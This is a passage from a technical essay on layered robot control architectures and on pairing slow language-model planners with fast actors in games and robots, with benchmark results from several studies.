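Around 1990, three groups dealt with this limitation by putting a planner back on top. Connell, who had built Herbert, designed a system called SSS with subsumption as its middle layer. Bonasso's *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control* (1991) used low-level skills as the building blocks of reaction plans, and his group later developed 3T. Gat designed ATLANTIS. Gat describes the three groups as working more or less independently, but they had read much of the same earlier work, including a 1989 thesis by James Firby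 that already contained a three-layer design. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the design than three separate discoveries would be.

*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, gives typical cycle times for 3T. The table combines these times with Gat's rules and uses the ATLANTIS names for the layers.

| Layer | Job | What it may store | Limit on computation | Cycle time in 3T |
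|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs feedback loops from sensors to motors | As little as possible, and only briefly | A fixed bound, short enough for stable control | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviours are active and sets their parameters | Memories of what has happened | No search or looking ahead | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Plans and does other slow computation | Predictions | None, but it runs separately | Seconds to tens of seconds |

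A language model that thinks for 20 seconds is no slower than the planners that 3T had to work with. Gat defines the deliberator as the layer whose computations are so slow that the robot may change behaviour several times before one finishes.

Gat uses exactly three layers because stored information can become wrong. A robot that stores nothing avoids this problem, but it has to rely entirely on its current sensor readings. Sonar can miss a smooth wall when the sound bounces away at an angle, and the robot may then drive into the wall. Remembering that the wall was there a second ago would help the robot avoid it. Gat therefore uses separate layers for computations that store nothing, those that store memories of the past, and those that store predictions about the future.

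Relying on memory also involves prediction, since a robot that steers by a remembered wall is predicting that the wall is still there. Gat (1993) accepts this in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, and attributes the problems with stored information to the predictions hidden in it. He recommends storing only information about predictable aspects of the world, for example by keeping it abstract. "The kitchen is through the second door" will probably stay true for longer than "the next two metres are clear". A robot can use the first statement to choose where to go, but it should use current sensor readings to check whether the way ahead is clear.

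### Reactive action packages

The sequencer has to carry out a task without planning, even though any step may go wrong. In both 3T and ATLANTIS, it builds on Firby's reactive action packages (RAPs). Each package contains a test for success and one or more methods, with the circumstances that suit each.

*Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1993) gives the example of opening a door. The task succeeds when the door is no longer closed. If the door is unlocked, the robot grasps the handle, turns the knob and pulls. If it is locked, the robot picks up a sledgehammer and pounds the door until it opens. A conventional planner has trouble with the second method because it works through every state the plan will produce, and nobody knows in advance how many blows the door will take. A package avoids this problem by repeating the blow and checking the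 door until it opens.

When a method fails, the sequencer tries another. Three methods that each fail 30% of the time would all fail only 2.7% of the time, if the failures are independent and the robot detects them. But a package can use only the methods that somebody has put in the library, and it reports a failure if none fits. Elsaesser and Slack warn that the RAP software is too slow to keep a robot safe in a changing environment, so they rely on low-level skills that are always active.

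### Who is in charge when the planner is late

In 3T, the planner assigns tasks to the sequencer. Bonasso and colleagues describe a space station repair robot whose planner arranges the day's jobs, assigns a task such as moving to a camera site, and goes on to the next when that one is complete. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls when the planner runs. It starts the planner, can stop it early, and looks up the results in a database. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (Gat, 1992) treats these results as advice because the robot's movements never depend directly on them.

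Both designs keep the lower layers running during planning, so a late plan need not cause a collision. They differ in how they can handle the end of a task. If the planner sends one task at a time and is still planning when the robot finishes, the robot has to wait. If each task takes 60 seconds and the planner then needs 20 seconds to choose the next, the robot is idle for a quarter of the time. Sending three tasks at once would cut this to a tenth, but the third task would be based on older observations. An ATLANTIS sequencer could avoid the wait by asking for advice 20 seconds before the task ends, though the programmer has to work out when it should ask and what the robot should do if no answer comes.

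Top-down control has an advantage too, because the planner can track the whole job. When an arm fails on the simulated space station robot, the sequencer switches to the other arm and the planner revises the assignments for later tasks. In an office building, the planner can detect that a detour will make the robot miss a deadline and abandon the trip. An ATLANTIS sequencer gets this kind of help only if its program requests it. Gat says designers can combine the two approaches, and some systems do.

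A robot's planner should be kept outside the control loop. According to Gat, the planning layer in Connell's SSS sits inside the loop, where it can slow the robot's reactions. SSS therefore needs a special table of responses to bypass the planner when speed matters.

Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, a large outdoor robot that covered about 40 metres of rough ground with three goals to visit. On the way to the second goal, Robbie detected new obstacles, so the planner revised its advice and Robbie went to the third goal first. Robbie moved at two metres per minute, so even a 20-second delay would have set it back only 67 centimetres. In a harder test, a simulated robot collected rocks, photographed moving "martians" and returned to base for fuel, covering more than 30 kilometres in over 20 hours.

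In one simulated run, the planner worked out that the robot could not collect red rocks and still get home on its remaining fuel, so the robot refuelled first. A late answer from the planner would have been dangerous even with every obstacle-avoidance behaviour working. The fast layers protect a robot from collisions but not from a bad choice of destination, unless the designer adds a rule for that, such as turning back when half the fuel is gone.

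### Alfred

Gat describes in detail a three-layer robot called Alfred, which competed in two events at a 1993 robot contest. Alfred was a cylinder twelve inches across with twelve sonars. Its controller ran on a small onboard computer. A laptop on top of the robot ran the sequencer and deliberator and communicated with the controller over a slow serial cable.

One routine in the controller was always running. At each moment it applied the first of these rules that fitted:

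1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle close in front, stop.
4. If there is an obstacle further ahead, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to the maximum.

A single sonar reading could slow Alfred down, but it took a series of clear readings to speed it up again, so the routine tolerated missed echoes. Suppose the sonar misses a box half the time and Alfred needs five clear readings in a row to reach full speed. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in 32. They may not be independent, since a surface that reflects one pulse away may reflect the next one too. The routine also doesn't provide the proof of safety that formal safety filters aim for.

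Backing up is a recovery procedure, which would normally belong in the sequencer. Gat put it in the controller because Alfred detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by the time it did, the drive mechanism was already under strain and needed quick relief. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the sequencer chose which way to turn, because the controller had no information on which to base the choice.

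Another behaviour followed walls by keeping a steady distance on one side. If a sonar suddenly measured a much greater distance, Alfred ignored the reading and steered towards the heading it had at the last valid one. The controller used this remembered heading for at most two metres, then stopped the robot if there was still no valid reading.

In the first event, Alfred had to escape from a furnished office through a door that could be in any of three places. The sequencer had it wander for a minute and recorded how far it got in each direction, which was enough to work out its position in a room of known size. Alfred then tried each of the three places in turn, with a time limit for each. It came second without doing any planning.

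In the second event, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map but not its position on it. The sequencer made the robot follow a wall and kept a list of the turns. The deliberator compared this list with the shapes of the walls on the map until only one place matched, then planned routes by trying every possibility. Alfred was the only robot to finish, although it had no sensor for coffeepots and somebody had to tell it when one was near.

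Gat says the planning was trivial by the standards of the field, and considers this a merit of the design. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days. But because the searches were small, Alfred is poor evidence about slow planners. Its sequencer and deliberator shared a version of the Lisp programming language that could run only one thread at a time, so a long search could have delayed the sequencer.

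### Weak points

People wrote the middle layers by hand, so they had to foresee each way a task might go wrong and decide how the robot should respond. Elsaesser and Slack hoped to reduce this work by having the robot turn plans it used often, such as the route to the mess hall, into new packages, but they had not yet built this.

The layers also need some way to use each other's information. *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, 1995) reports that researchers had largely agreed on three layers, but had no principled method for turning detailed sensor data into the symbols a planner uses and did not know how to keep fast reactions and slow reasoning in step. Alfred's programmer had to describe the maze twice, once as open space for planning routes and once as walls for working out the robot's position.

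Information can get lost between layers. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot whose top layer sends the middle layer a destination and a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer reports whether the robot arrived, but in the sample program the top layer removes the destination from its list either way. An obstacle can therefore make the robot skip a delivery and not try again.

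Gat admits that the guidelines are "not derived from fundamental theoretical considerations". They summarise what had worked on real robots, and a planner could go in the controller if it were fast enough to keep up with changes in the world. There is also more evidence for the lower layers than for the planner. Two of the four applications that Bonasso and colleagues describe did not use the planner, including a robot called Chip that picked up hundreds of pieces of trash.

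### A language model in each layer

The rules for the controller exclude nearly all language models. At the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured, a model can produce only two tokens in a tenth of a second. A small model that answers in a single pass might control something slow, but even its slowest answers would have to meet the time limit. The harness would also have to remove old observations from the prompt after a fixed time, much as Alfred's controller stopped relying on its last good heading after two metres. Ordinary code is a better choice for balancing, steering or stopping.

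A language model in the sequencer could make good use of a record of what the robot has already tried. But it could generate only about ten tokens in half a second, so it would have to choose from a list of behaviours without reasoning at length. Alternatively, a slow model could write the packages before the robot starts work, and ordinary code could run them. The thinking time would then hardly matter, and the designer could test each package in simulation. This could remove much of the work of writing packages by hand, though a model may overlook the same unusual failures that a programmer would.

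A model that reasons for 20 seconds fits naturally as the deliberator. It should run separately and give advice that is likely to still apply when it arrives. In Mario, for example, it should advise "take the upper platform" rather than "hold jump for eight frames". The sequencer must be able to carry out the advice, and it should check that the advice still applies.

A designer who uses a language model still faces the translation problem that Hexmoor and Kortenkamp described. The model can read a description in plain English, but the designer has to decide what to include in it, such as the lock status of the doors in System Switch.

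## Running a slow reasoner beside a fast actor

A three-layer robot could use a slow planner because its faster layers kept it moving. When a language model is the slow planner, it still has to give the fast actor conclusions that the actor can use. Designers have tried four ways of connecting the two. The actor can read the planner's reasoning while the planner is still writing it. The planner can finish first and then send a plan or a program. It can update a goal or scene description at a steady rate. Or it can study past attempts and write instructions before the next attempt starts.

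The connections differ in how old the planner's information is when the actor uses it. Suppose the planner takes p seconds to process an observation. In the first two rows of the table, it starts on a new observation as soon as it finishes the previous one.

| What the actor receives | Age of the observation behind it | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 0 to p | A planner whose reasoning other programs can read |
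| A finished plan or program | p to 2p | Commands that the actor or ordinary code can carry out |
| A goal refreshed every R seconds | p to p + R | An actor that copes with an old goal |
| Instructions written between attempts | Nothing about the current attempt | Past attempts to study, and preferably saved situations to replay |

Unfinished reasoning is the freshest, though at the start of each round there is little of it to read.

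### Reading unfinished thoughts

Wen and colleagues built AgileThinker, which runs two DeepSeek models side by side. R1, the planner, reasons at length, often while the game advances by several steps. V3, the actor, answers without long reasoning. Towards the end of each step, the harness gives V3 the latest observation and whatever R1 has written so far, and V3 chooses one action. The prompt includes the turn on which R1 began reasoning and describes that reasoning as a reference that may no longer fit the situation. V3 can ignore it, much as an ATLANTIS sequencer could ignore its planner.

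The test, called Real-Time Reasoning Gym, has three games:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. The score depends on how few steps the crossing takes, with a limit of 100.
- In Snake, food disappears after a fixed number of steps, and the snake can trap itself as it grows.
- In Overcooked, the player cooks and serves onion soup with a scripted partner that switches between jobs at random.

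The researchers made the games harder by lengthening the shortest route across the road, adding obstacles for the snake, or lengthening the kitchen counter. They scaled scores so that 1 was the best result seen in each game. They measured time in tokens, advancing the game one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens that a model generated. Each agent played 32 times per setting, with four attempts at each of eight versions of the game.

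With 8,000 tokens per step, V3 alone scored 0.89 on the easy games and 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50. The next table shows the results at medium difficulty as the game sped up. The column marked "R1's code" covers runs in which R1 wrote a program that chose the moves.

| Tokens per step | V3 alone | R1 alone | R1's code | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
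| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

V3's score stays the same because it had at most 4,000 tokens per step in all four conditions. R1's score collapses between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, where its reasoning no longer fits into the time available. In one game of Snake, V3 running alone went for the nearest food and moved into a position where it was bound to crash three steps later. R1 running alone recognised that trap, but it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier, so the default action moved the snake. In AgileThinker, the actor had R1's warning in its prompt and steered towards safer food.

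A simpler remedy would be to make R1 stop early and answer at every step. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, this agent scored 0.01, while V3 scored 0.39. Cutting off R1's reasoning usually produced no action, so most of its useful moves came when the reasoning ended within the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.66 in Overcooked at medium difficulty, compared with 0.37 for V3, but it still scored zero in Freeway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lets the user set a thinking budget, but it also did poorly when it had fewer tokens per step. In Freeway it scored 0.93 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.09 with 8,000, and it often overran its budget. Truncation can therefore work if most of the reasoning fits within the limit anyway, which a designer can check from recorded reasoning lengths.

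The designer of a pair also has to decide how much of each step to reserve for the actor. Wen and colleagues tried shares from 500 to 8,000 tokens in an 8,000-token step. With 500, V3 had too little time to use R1's reasoning. With a very large share, V3 started early, missed what R1 wrote later in the step, and then sat idle. The best share was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the length of V3's longest answers when nothing cut them off. The pair beat both single models over a wide range of shares, so a rough setting is enough.

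Two models running in parallel also have more computation than one. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers made R1 and V3 take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens per step than a single model could. In the short program on the project page, hosted by Stanford's SALT Lab, if the actor has 2,000 of a step's 8,000 tokens, the planner gets the other 6,000. The average score over the three games was 0.72 with shared computation and 0.77 with full parallel running, compared with 0.39 for V3 alone and 0.11 for R1 alone. Extra computation therefore accounts for little of the advantage. However, V3 on its own stopped as soon as it had an answer and left the rest of the step unused. It might have scored higher if it had used that time to propose several moves and compare them.

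The researchers then replaced the token clock with a real one. They used DeepSeek's online service and set each step to six minutes, about how long the service takes to generate 8,000 tokens.

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| R1 alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The newer DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with or without reasoning, gave a similar result on hard games with steps of 350 seconds. The pair scored 0.60 to 0.70, while the better of the two single agents scored 0.31 to 0.52.

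Each step lasts six minutes, so a 100-step game takes ten hours. At 0.047 seconds per token, the share of each step that works best for the actor is a minute and a half in Snake and nearly four minutes in Freeway, which is too slow to play Mario. The results are good evidence for pairing models when a decision every few minutes is enough. An actor that must respond within half a second would have to be much smaller, and it might not be able to interpret several thousand tokens of unfinished reasoning.

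### Sharing memory instead of text

A fast actor also needs time to read the planner's output, because a model normally has to process new text before it can respond to it, and the planner produces new text all the time. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, avoid this delay by running several routines of one model that share the internal results it stores for each token. The background routine stores these results as it thinks, and the action routine uses them directly. On one graphics processor, a choice based on a short ready-made prompt took about 26 milliseconds, while processing 4,096 tokens of new text took at least 135 milliseconds. With two routines running in Qwen3.6-35B, the model used in most of the tests, each generated tokens at 88% of the speed of one running alone. However, the actor has to be the same model as the planner, because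 a different model could not use the stored results.

The system, AsyncLLM, played two scenarios from Doom. The background routine chose a course of action, such as turning until the player faced the rightmost enemy, and the action routine converted this into individual moves. The agent kept the benefit of reasoning and reacted much faster than the same model did when it wrote a short paragraph before each move.

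Yakushev and colleagues give more exact figures for a monitoring task with 34 computer system logs. The agent reads the logs as they arrive and has to spot faults such as memory leaks.

| Agent | Faults identified | Share of the log read before answering | Model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Stops to consider an answer after each part | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
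| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

In AsyncLLM, a pass can produce one token for each routine, and about two routines were active on average, so it saved time but probably not much computation. The differences of two and three faults could be due to chance. The prompt had a clearer effect. All three agents were told to consider only resource problems and to keep their reasoning short. Without those instructions, the model investigated unrelated oddities, fell behind the logs and identified fewer than 10% of the faults. A background planner still needs a limit on how far behind it may fall.

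### Sending finished plans

Many providers hide their models' reasoning, so an actor can see only the planner's final answer. Wen and colleagues tested such a pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Freeway. With 8,000 tokens per step, the pair scored 0.31 and the planner alone scored 0.25. With 4,000, the pair scored 0.26 and the planner 0.05. The actor alone scored 0.12. When each step allowed more than 8,000 tokens, the pair did no better than the planner. AgileThinker scored 0.85 in the same game with 8,000 tokens. The gap is large, but the two pairs used different models, so it is only weak evidence that access to unfinished reasoning is valuable.

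A finished plan can also be a program that reads the current state at every step, as in *VLCP*. Such a program goes out of date more slowly than a list of moves. R1's programs did very well in Freeway, where trying every sequence of moves is quick. They scored about 0.95 on the two slower clocks and slightly outscored AgileThinker on the hardest roads, 0.53 to 0.51. In Snake, a typical program looked five moves ahead and missed traps beyond that. In Overcooked, the programs' moves depended on what the cook was holding but hardly on what the partner was doing. A cook with an onion and no free pot stood still instead of putting the onion down and serving the finished soup.

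DPT-Agent, a 2025 system for working alongside a person in real time, also connects a reasoning model to ordinary software. Its fast part is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of modes and rules for switching between them, and never responds late. According to Wen and colleagues, earlier systems with a fast and a slow part either ran the two independently or made one wait for the other to finish, so the fast part could not use unfinished reasoning.

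Finished plans work best when each command keeps the actor busy for a long time. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole skills as commands, such as collecting diamonds. The software works out the preliminary steps, like making the right pickaxe, without calling the model. While one skill runs, the planner keeps proposing the next. A buffer holds only the latest proposal, so the actor never works through a queue of old ones. The planner can also mark a proposal as urgent, which stops the current skill at once.

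How much time this saves depends on the length of the skills. If n actions each take a seconds and planning each one takes p seconds, the total is:

- planning and acting in turn: n(p + a)
- planning during the previous action: p + (n − 1) × max(p, a) + a

If a task has ten actions and the planner takes 20 seconds to choose each one, planning the next action while the current one runs cuts the total time from 800 seconds to 620 when each action takes 60 seconds. After the first plan, the actor never waits. When each action takes five seconds, the total falls only from 250 seconds to 205, and the actor is idle for 15 seconds between actions. In Minecraft, planning took a few seconds and some skills took minutes. But the planner chooses the next action before the current one has ended, so it has to predict how the current one will turn out.

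Li and colleagues tested teams of these agents against Minecraft's most powerful monsters while the game ran without pausing. Teams of ten killed the Ender Dragon in 11 of 12 attempts, teams of five in 5 of 12, and teams of three in none. Teams of ten won 6 of 12 when they received images instead of text, which made the planner slower and less accurate. In fights between equal teams, agents that planned and acted in parallel clearly outperformed agents that alternated between the two. Li and colleagues credit this mainly to the parallel agents' ability to interrupt an action to change targets or heal. The alternating agents could not interrupt an action, so the test does not separate the value of interruption from the value of planning in parallel.

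### Caching a plan and checking it in the background

The planner can also give the actor a list of targets and keep checking whether the list still makes sense. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated fires, floods and windstorms, where an agent has to rescue objects worth one or five points before the hazard damages them. The simulation kept running while the agent was thinking. In the paper's system, Rapid-Reflex Async-Reflect, a language model lists the objects to rescue in order, and ordinary software moves the agent to each one and picks it up. Meanwhile, a second model call uses the latest observation to check whether the current action is still appropriate and, if it isn't, names a better target.

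| Agent | Average share of the total value rescued |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, deciding before every action | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, deciding before every action | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 after training on 1,000 examples from GPT-5 | 0.35 |
| Fixed rules with a background check | 0.37 |
| Cached list | 0.40 |
| Cached list with a background check | 0.44 |

Zheng and colleagues compare their score of 0.44 with the 0.25 of untrained GPT-3.5. But their background checks use a GPT-3.5 trained on those same examples, so 0.35 is a fairer baseline, which removes about half of the apparent gain. The background check nearly doubles the score of the fixed rules but adds only 0.04 to that of the cached list. Much of its value comes from replacing poor targets, and a list that a model has already reasoned about contains fewer of them.

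The cached list also saves time because one call covers many actions. The agent with the list waited an average of 0.40 seconds before each action and carried out 20 actions per attempt, while GPT-5 waited four seconds and carried out nine. These waiting times exclude background computation.

### Two speeds inside a robot's controller

Several robot policies now combine slow planning with fast control. Two examples from 2025 are GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, and Hi Robot, which follows open-ended instructions. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

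Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting While Understanding*, split an existing model of this kind, UniVLA, in two. The understanding part processes the images and the instruction three to five times per second and stores its result. The action part runs at every step of the control loop, 20 times per second, using the latest stored result, the current positions of the robot's joints and the last second of movements. The stored result is a set of internal numbers, so the model doesn't have to describe the scene in words.

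The action part receives no new images of its own. Between refreshes it can correct the arm's movement, but it cannot detect that somebody has moved the cup. If the understanding part takes 250 milliseconds and starts again at once, each movement is based on an image between 250 and 500 milliseconds old. That is acceptable for a cup on a table but much less so for a ball in flight. Yan and colleagues have not tested fast-moving tasks.

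Simply splitting the model made it worse. The researchers measured this on a set of long simulated tasks:

| Version of UniVLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with both parts in step | 92.0% |
| Split, reusing old results | 85.2% |
| Split, with a record of recent movements | 86.4% |
| Split, trained on old results | 89.0% |
| Split, with both additions | 91.2% |

An old result doesn't reliably show how far the task has progressed. For example, the action part may still be using a result from when the gripper was above the cup after the gripper has closed on the cup. The record of recent movements gives some information about progress, but training on old results helped more. The researchers paired each movement in training with a result from up to about a second earlier, so the action part learned to allow for the delay.

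On two real robot arms, the split model succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts and the original in 47. On one of the arms, the average time per task fell from 17.4 to 13.1 seconds. Another method, A2C2, could compute updates faster than the split model (61.6 per second compared with 35.6) but succeeded in only 24 of 60 attempts.

A planner that takes 20 seconds is about 80 times slower than this understanding part, and training covered delays of only about a second. An internal description of where the gripper is relative to the cup would be useless after 20 seconds, so a slower planner would have to follow Gat's recommendation and send something more abstract, such as "put the cup in the sink". The training method should still carry over, because anyone who can train the actor can show it advice as old as the advice it will get in use.

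### Teaching the actor between attempts

Pan and colleagues remove the slow model from the game altogether. In their method, TORSI (October 2026), GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher for Jev, the faster model that outscored it on a live clock. Jev's weights do not change, only its written instructions. A round of teaching has four steps, and each game has its own instructions:

1. Jev plays ten tasks on the live clock, while the harness records what it observed, what it chose and how late each action took effect.
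2. The teacher studies the failures. It goes back to saved moments and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down.
3. The teacher drafts instructions. Jev tries them at normal speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten different tasks with the finished instructions, which replace the old ones only if the average score rises.

Many of the lessons concern timing and control. In Mario, one lesson is to release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, Jev learns to check the next turn as well as the immediate move, and to keep an escape route rather than chase food into a dead end. After two rounds, Pan and colleagues tested Jev on ten new tasks per game, with no calls to the teacher.

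| Game | Jev before | Jev after |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.78 | 25.02 |
| Snake | 14.98 | 26.59 |
| Tetris | 17.73 | 27.77 |
| Temple | 10.86 | 24.90 |
| River | 8.63 | 24.87 |
| Bird | 7.07 | 16.00 |
| Average | 13.51 | 24.19 |

In the second round, the new instructions for Mario and Temple lowered the validation scores and so failed the acceptance test, and Jev kept the first-round instructions.

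Practice mattered even more. After one round of the full method, Jev averaged 19.35. When the teacher only read the records of failed games and wrote instructions, Jev averaged 13.08, slightly below its starting score. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, and practice by Jev alone gave 13.07. In the version without practice, the Snake instructions lowered the validation score from 16.59 to 5.29, and the acceptance test rejected them. A strong model's explanation of a failure is therefore unreliable until someone tries it, and it has to work at the student's speed. The full method also included more practice in total than the other versions, so part of its lead may come from the amount of practice rather than from combining the two kinds.

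Teaching cost $24.39 for all six games. GPT-6.1-sol's own live play is much weaker and costs about 51 cents per task, so the same money would have paid for 48 tasks. Pan and colleagues also adapted three other methods for improving an agent's instructions or software. At similar cost, these reached averages of 13.22 to 16.59, though their search budgets differed.

Instructions written in advance cannot include reasoning about the current situation. The teacher can write "keep an escape route", but Jev has to work out which corridor on this particular board leads out in about a third of a second. This may be why even the improved Jev scores well below the 43.85 that GPT-6.1-sol reaches when the game waits for it. The instructions also cover only the kinds of trouble that came up in practice, and nobody has tested them in a game that the teacher had not seen. The teacher's experiments depend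 on returning to a saved moment, which is possible in a game or simulator but not for a physical robot that has dropped a glass.

A designer could use both kinds of help, with instructions from past attempts handling common situations and a planner running beside the actor working on unusual ones. The actor would then depend less often on advice that arrives late.

### Old advice

An actor can take advice about a past situation as if it described the present one. When Yan and colleagues split their robot's model, performance fell from 92.0% to 85.2%, which gives some idea of the harm even when advice is less than a second old. In AgileThinker, V3 can compare R1's reasoning with the current board because the prompt includes both. Advice with a reason, such as "go left, because the right-hand lane will be blocked", is more useful here than a bare "go left" because the actor can check the reason.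 The one-slot buffer in Minecraft guarantees only that the actor gets the newest plan, which may still be wrong by the time the current skill ends.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how far the world has moved on since the model made its list:

- staleness = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The four S terms measure the time that has passed, how far the agent has moved, which objects have changed, and how much the fire, flood or wind has changed. The λ terms are their weights. When the weighted total reaches 0.6, the system discards the list and requests a new one. The third term, S_O, counts valuable objects more heavily by giving each object weight 1 + βv, where v is its value and β is a constant. With β = 1, an object worth five points has weight 6 and an object worth one point has weight 2. In a scene with one five-point object and two one-point objects, S_O is 0.6 when only the five-point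 object has changed and 0.2 when only a single one-point object has.

This score is quick to compute, but it measures all change, including change that doesn't affect the plan. The passage of time and the agent's own movement raise it even when everything is going to plan, while one blocked doorway on the route may hardly raise it. Shakey's executor tested only the conditions that the rest of the plan depended on. With a list of conditions from the planner, of the kind that DoReMi uses, the agent would detect the blocked doorway.

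### An actor that cannot use the advice

A fast actor may be unable to follow a slow reasoner's good advice, and sometimes it does worse than the reasoner would alone. In Snake with 32,000 tokens per step, R1 usually finished in time and scored 0.96 alone, but the score was 0.83 when V3 had the final say. The gap was wider with DeepSeek-V3.2 on harder boards, where the reasoner scored 0.74 alone and 0.57 when the actor had the final say. If a plan arrives while the observation it was based on is still current, the harness should probably carry it out directly and let the actor decide only when the plan is late.

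Advice can also distract an actor that needs no help. On easy Snake boards, V3 scored 0.77 alone and 0.69 with R1's reasoning in its prompt. On hard versions of Freeway and Overcooked, run at the fastest clock with DeepSeek-V3.2, the pair did slightly worse than the actor alone. Wen and colleagues do not explain these cases. R1's reasoning may have fallen so far behind the game that it was little use, while V3 still had to read it.

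Written instructions also may not suit every actor. Pan and colleagues gave Jev's instructions unchanged to three other models. StartLux 4B's average rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of the gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed gained only 1.35 points, perhaps partly because it occasionally answers very slowly, which instructions cannot fix. StartLux 27B improved on average but fell from 33.12 to 24.08 in Tetris. It had been nearly twice as good as Jev at that game, and rules that correct a weaker player's mistakes may have overridden its better moves. A designer who changes the actor should therefore repeat the acceptance test with the new one.

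### Conflicting goals

Successive pieces of advice can conflict even when each is sensible. Wen and colleagues found this in the programs that R1 wrote for Overcooked. If the cook was holding an onion while a finished soup stood in another pot, one program put the onion in an empty pot first, but another, written later in the game, served the soup first. When one program replaces another, the cook may turn around halfway, and it can go back and forth without finishing either job. The GPT-5 agent that Zheng and colleagues tested had a similar problem with no second model involved. In one simulated fire, it kept switching which object it was trying to save and lost the time it needed to reach any of them.

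Committing to a list prevents this but makes the agent somewhat rigid. In the same fire, the agent with a cached list went for the most valuable objects and rescued 8.5 of the 13 points available, but it passed over a low-value object close by. With the background check, it picked up that object before crossing the room. The check didn't cause dithering because it continued the current action by default and could propose another only after judging the current one inappropriate. A planner that sends whole new plans could follow the same rule. It would need to receive the actor's current goal along with the observation and give a reason for any change, such as a blocked route or a target that has burned.

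## Preparing an action for the moment it takes effect

Even when a planner knows the actor's current goal, the situation it reasons about will have changed by the time its answer arrives. The robot causes some of that change itself, because its fast layers keep it moving while the planner thinks. The planner could allow for this by predicting where the robot will be when the answer arrives and planning from there. Since 2025, robotics researchers have developed several ways to do this for delays of a fraction of a second.

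Most of this work uses vision-language-action models that produce action chunks. An action chunk is a short run of future actions from one computation, such as 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each. If the model takes δ milliseconds to compute a chunk and the robot starts a new action every Δt milliseconds, the delay in steps is:

- d = δ/Δt, rounded down

When computing a new chunk takes 100 milliseconds and each action lasts 20 milliseconds, the robot carries out five more actions between taking the camera image and starting the new chunk. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in that time, so it is no longer where the image showed it when the new actions begin.

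The robot could stop while the model computes. If the robot runs half a second of actions and then waits 100 milliseconds, it is idle for a sixth of the time. Stopping and starting also makes it move differently from the demonstrations it learned from, which can cause mistakes.

The robot can also keep running the old chunk and switch as soon as the new one is ready, skipping the five actions whose time has passed. This naive switching avoids the pause, but the two chunks may follow different plans. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk takes the arm over the top and the new one underneath, so the arm jerks when it switches. Averaging the two chunks makes the jerk smaller but can send the arm towards the obstacle.

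### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several rounds. Suppose a chunk has H = 16 actions, the robot runs s = 5 actions between the start of one computation and the next, and the delay is d = 4 steps.

1. After five actions, a background process takes the newest observation and starts computing. Eleven actions of the old chunk remain.
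2. The process estimates the delay as the longest of the recent ones, which is four steps here.
3. It fixes the next four actions, because the robot will carry them out before the new chunk is ready.
4. It generates 16 new actions. In each round of refinement, it compares the emerging chunk with the old one and pushes the new actions towards the old ones, strongly at the beginning of the chunk and weakly later on.
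5. When the chunk is ready, the robot skips the four actions it has already carried out and continues from the fifth.

The strength of the push on action i, counting from zero, is 1 for the fixed actions and 0 for those beyond the end of the old chunk. In between it is:

- W_i = c_i (exp(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1), where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

| Action | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11–15 |
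|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

The weights decline gradually because four fixed actions alone may not stop the model from changing its plan at the fifth. The later actions have low weights so that the model can still respond to the new image.

The method needs a chunk at least twice as long as the delay of d actions. The robot has to run at least d actions before the next chunk is ready, and the old chunk must then have another d actions left to cover the next computation.

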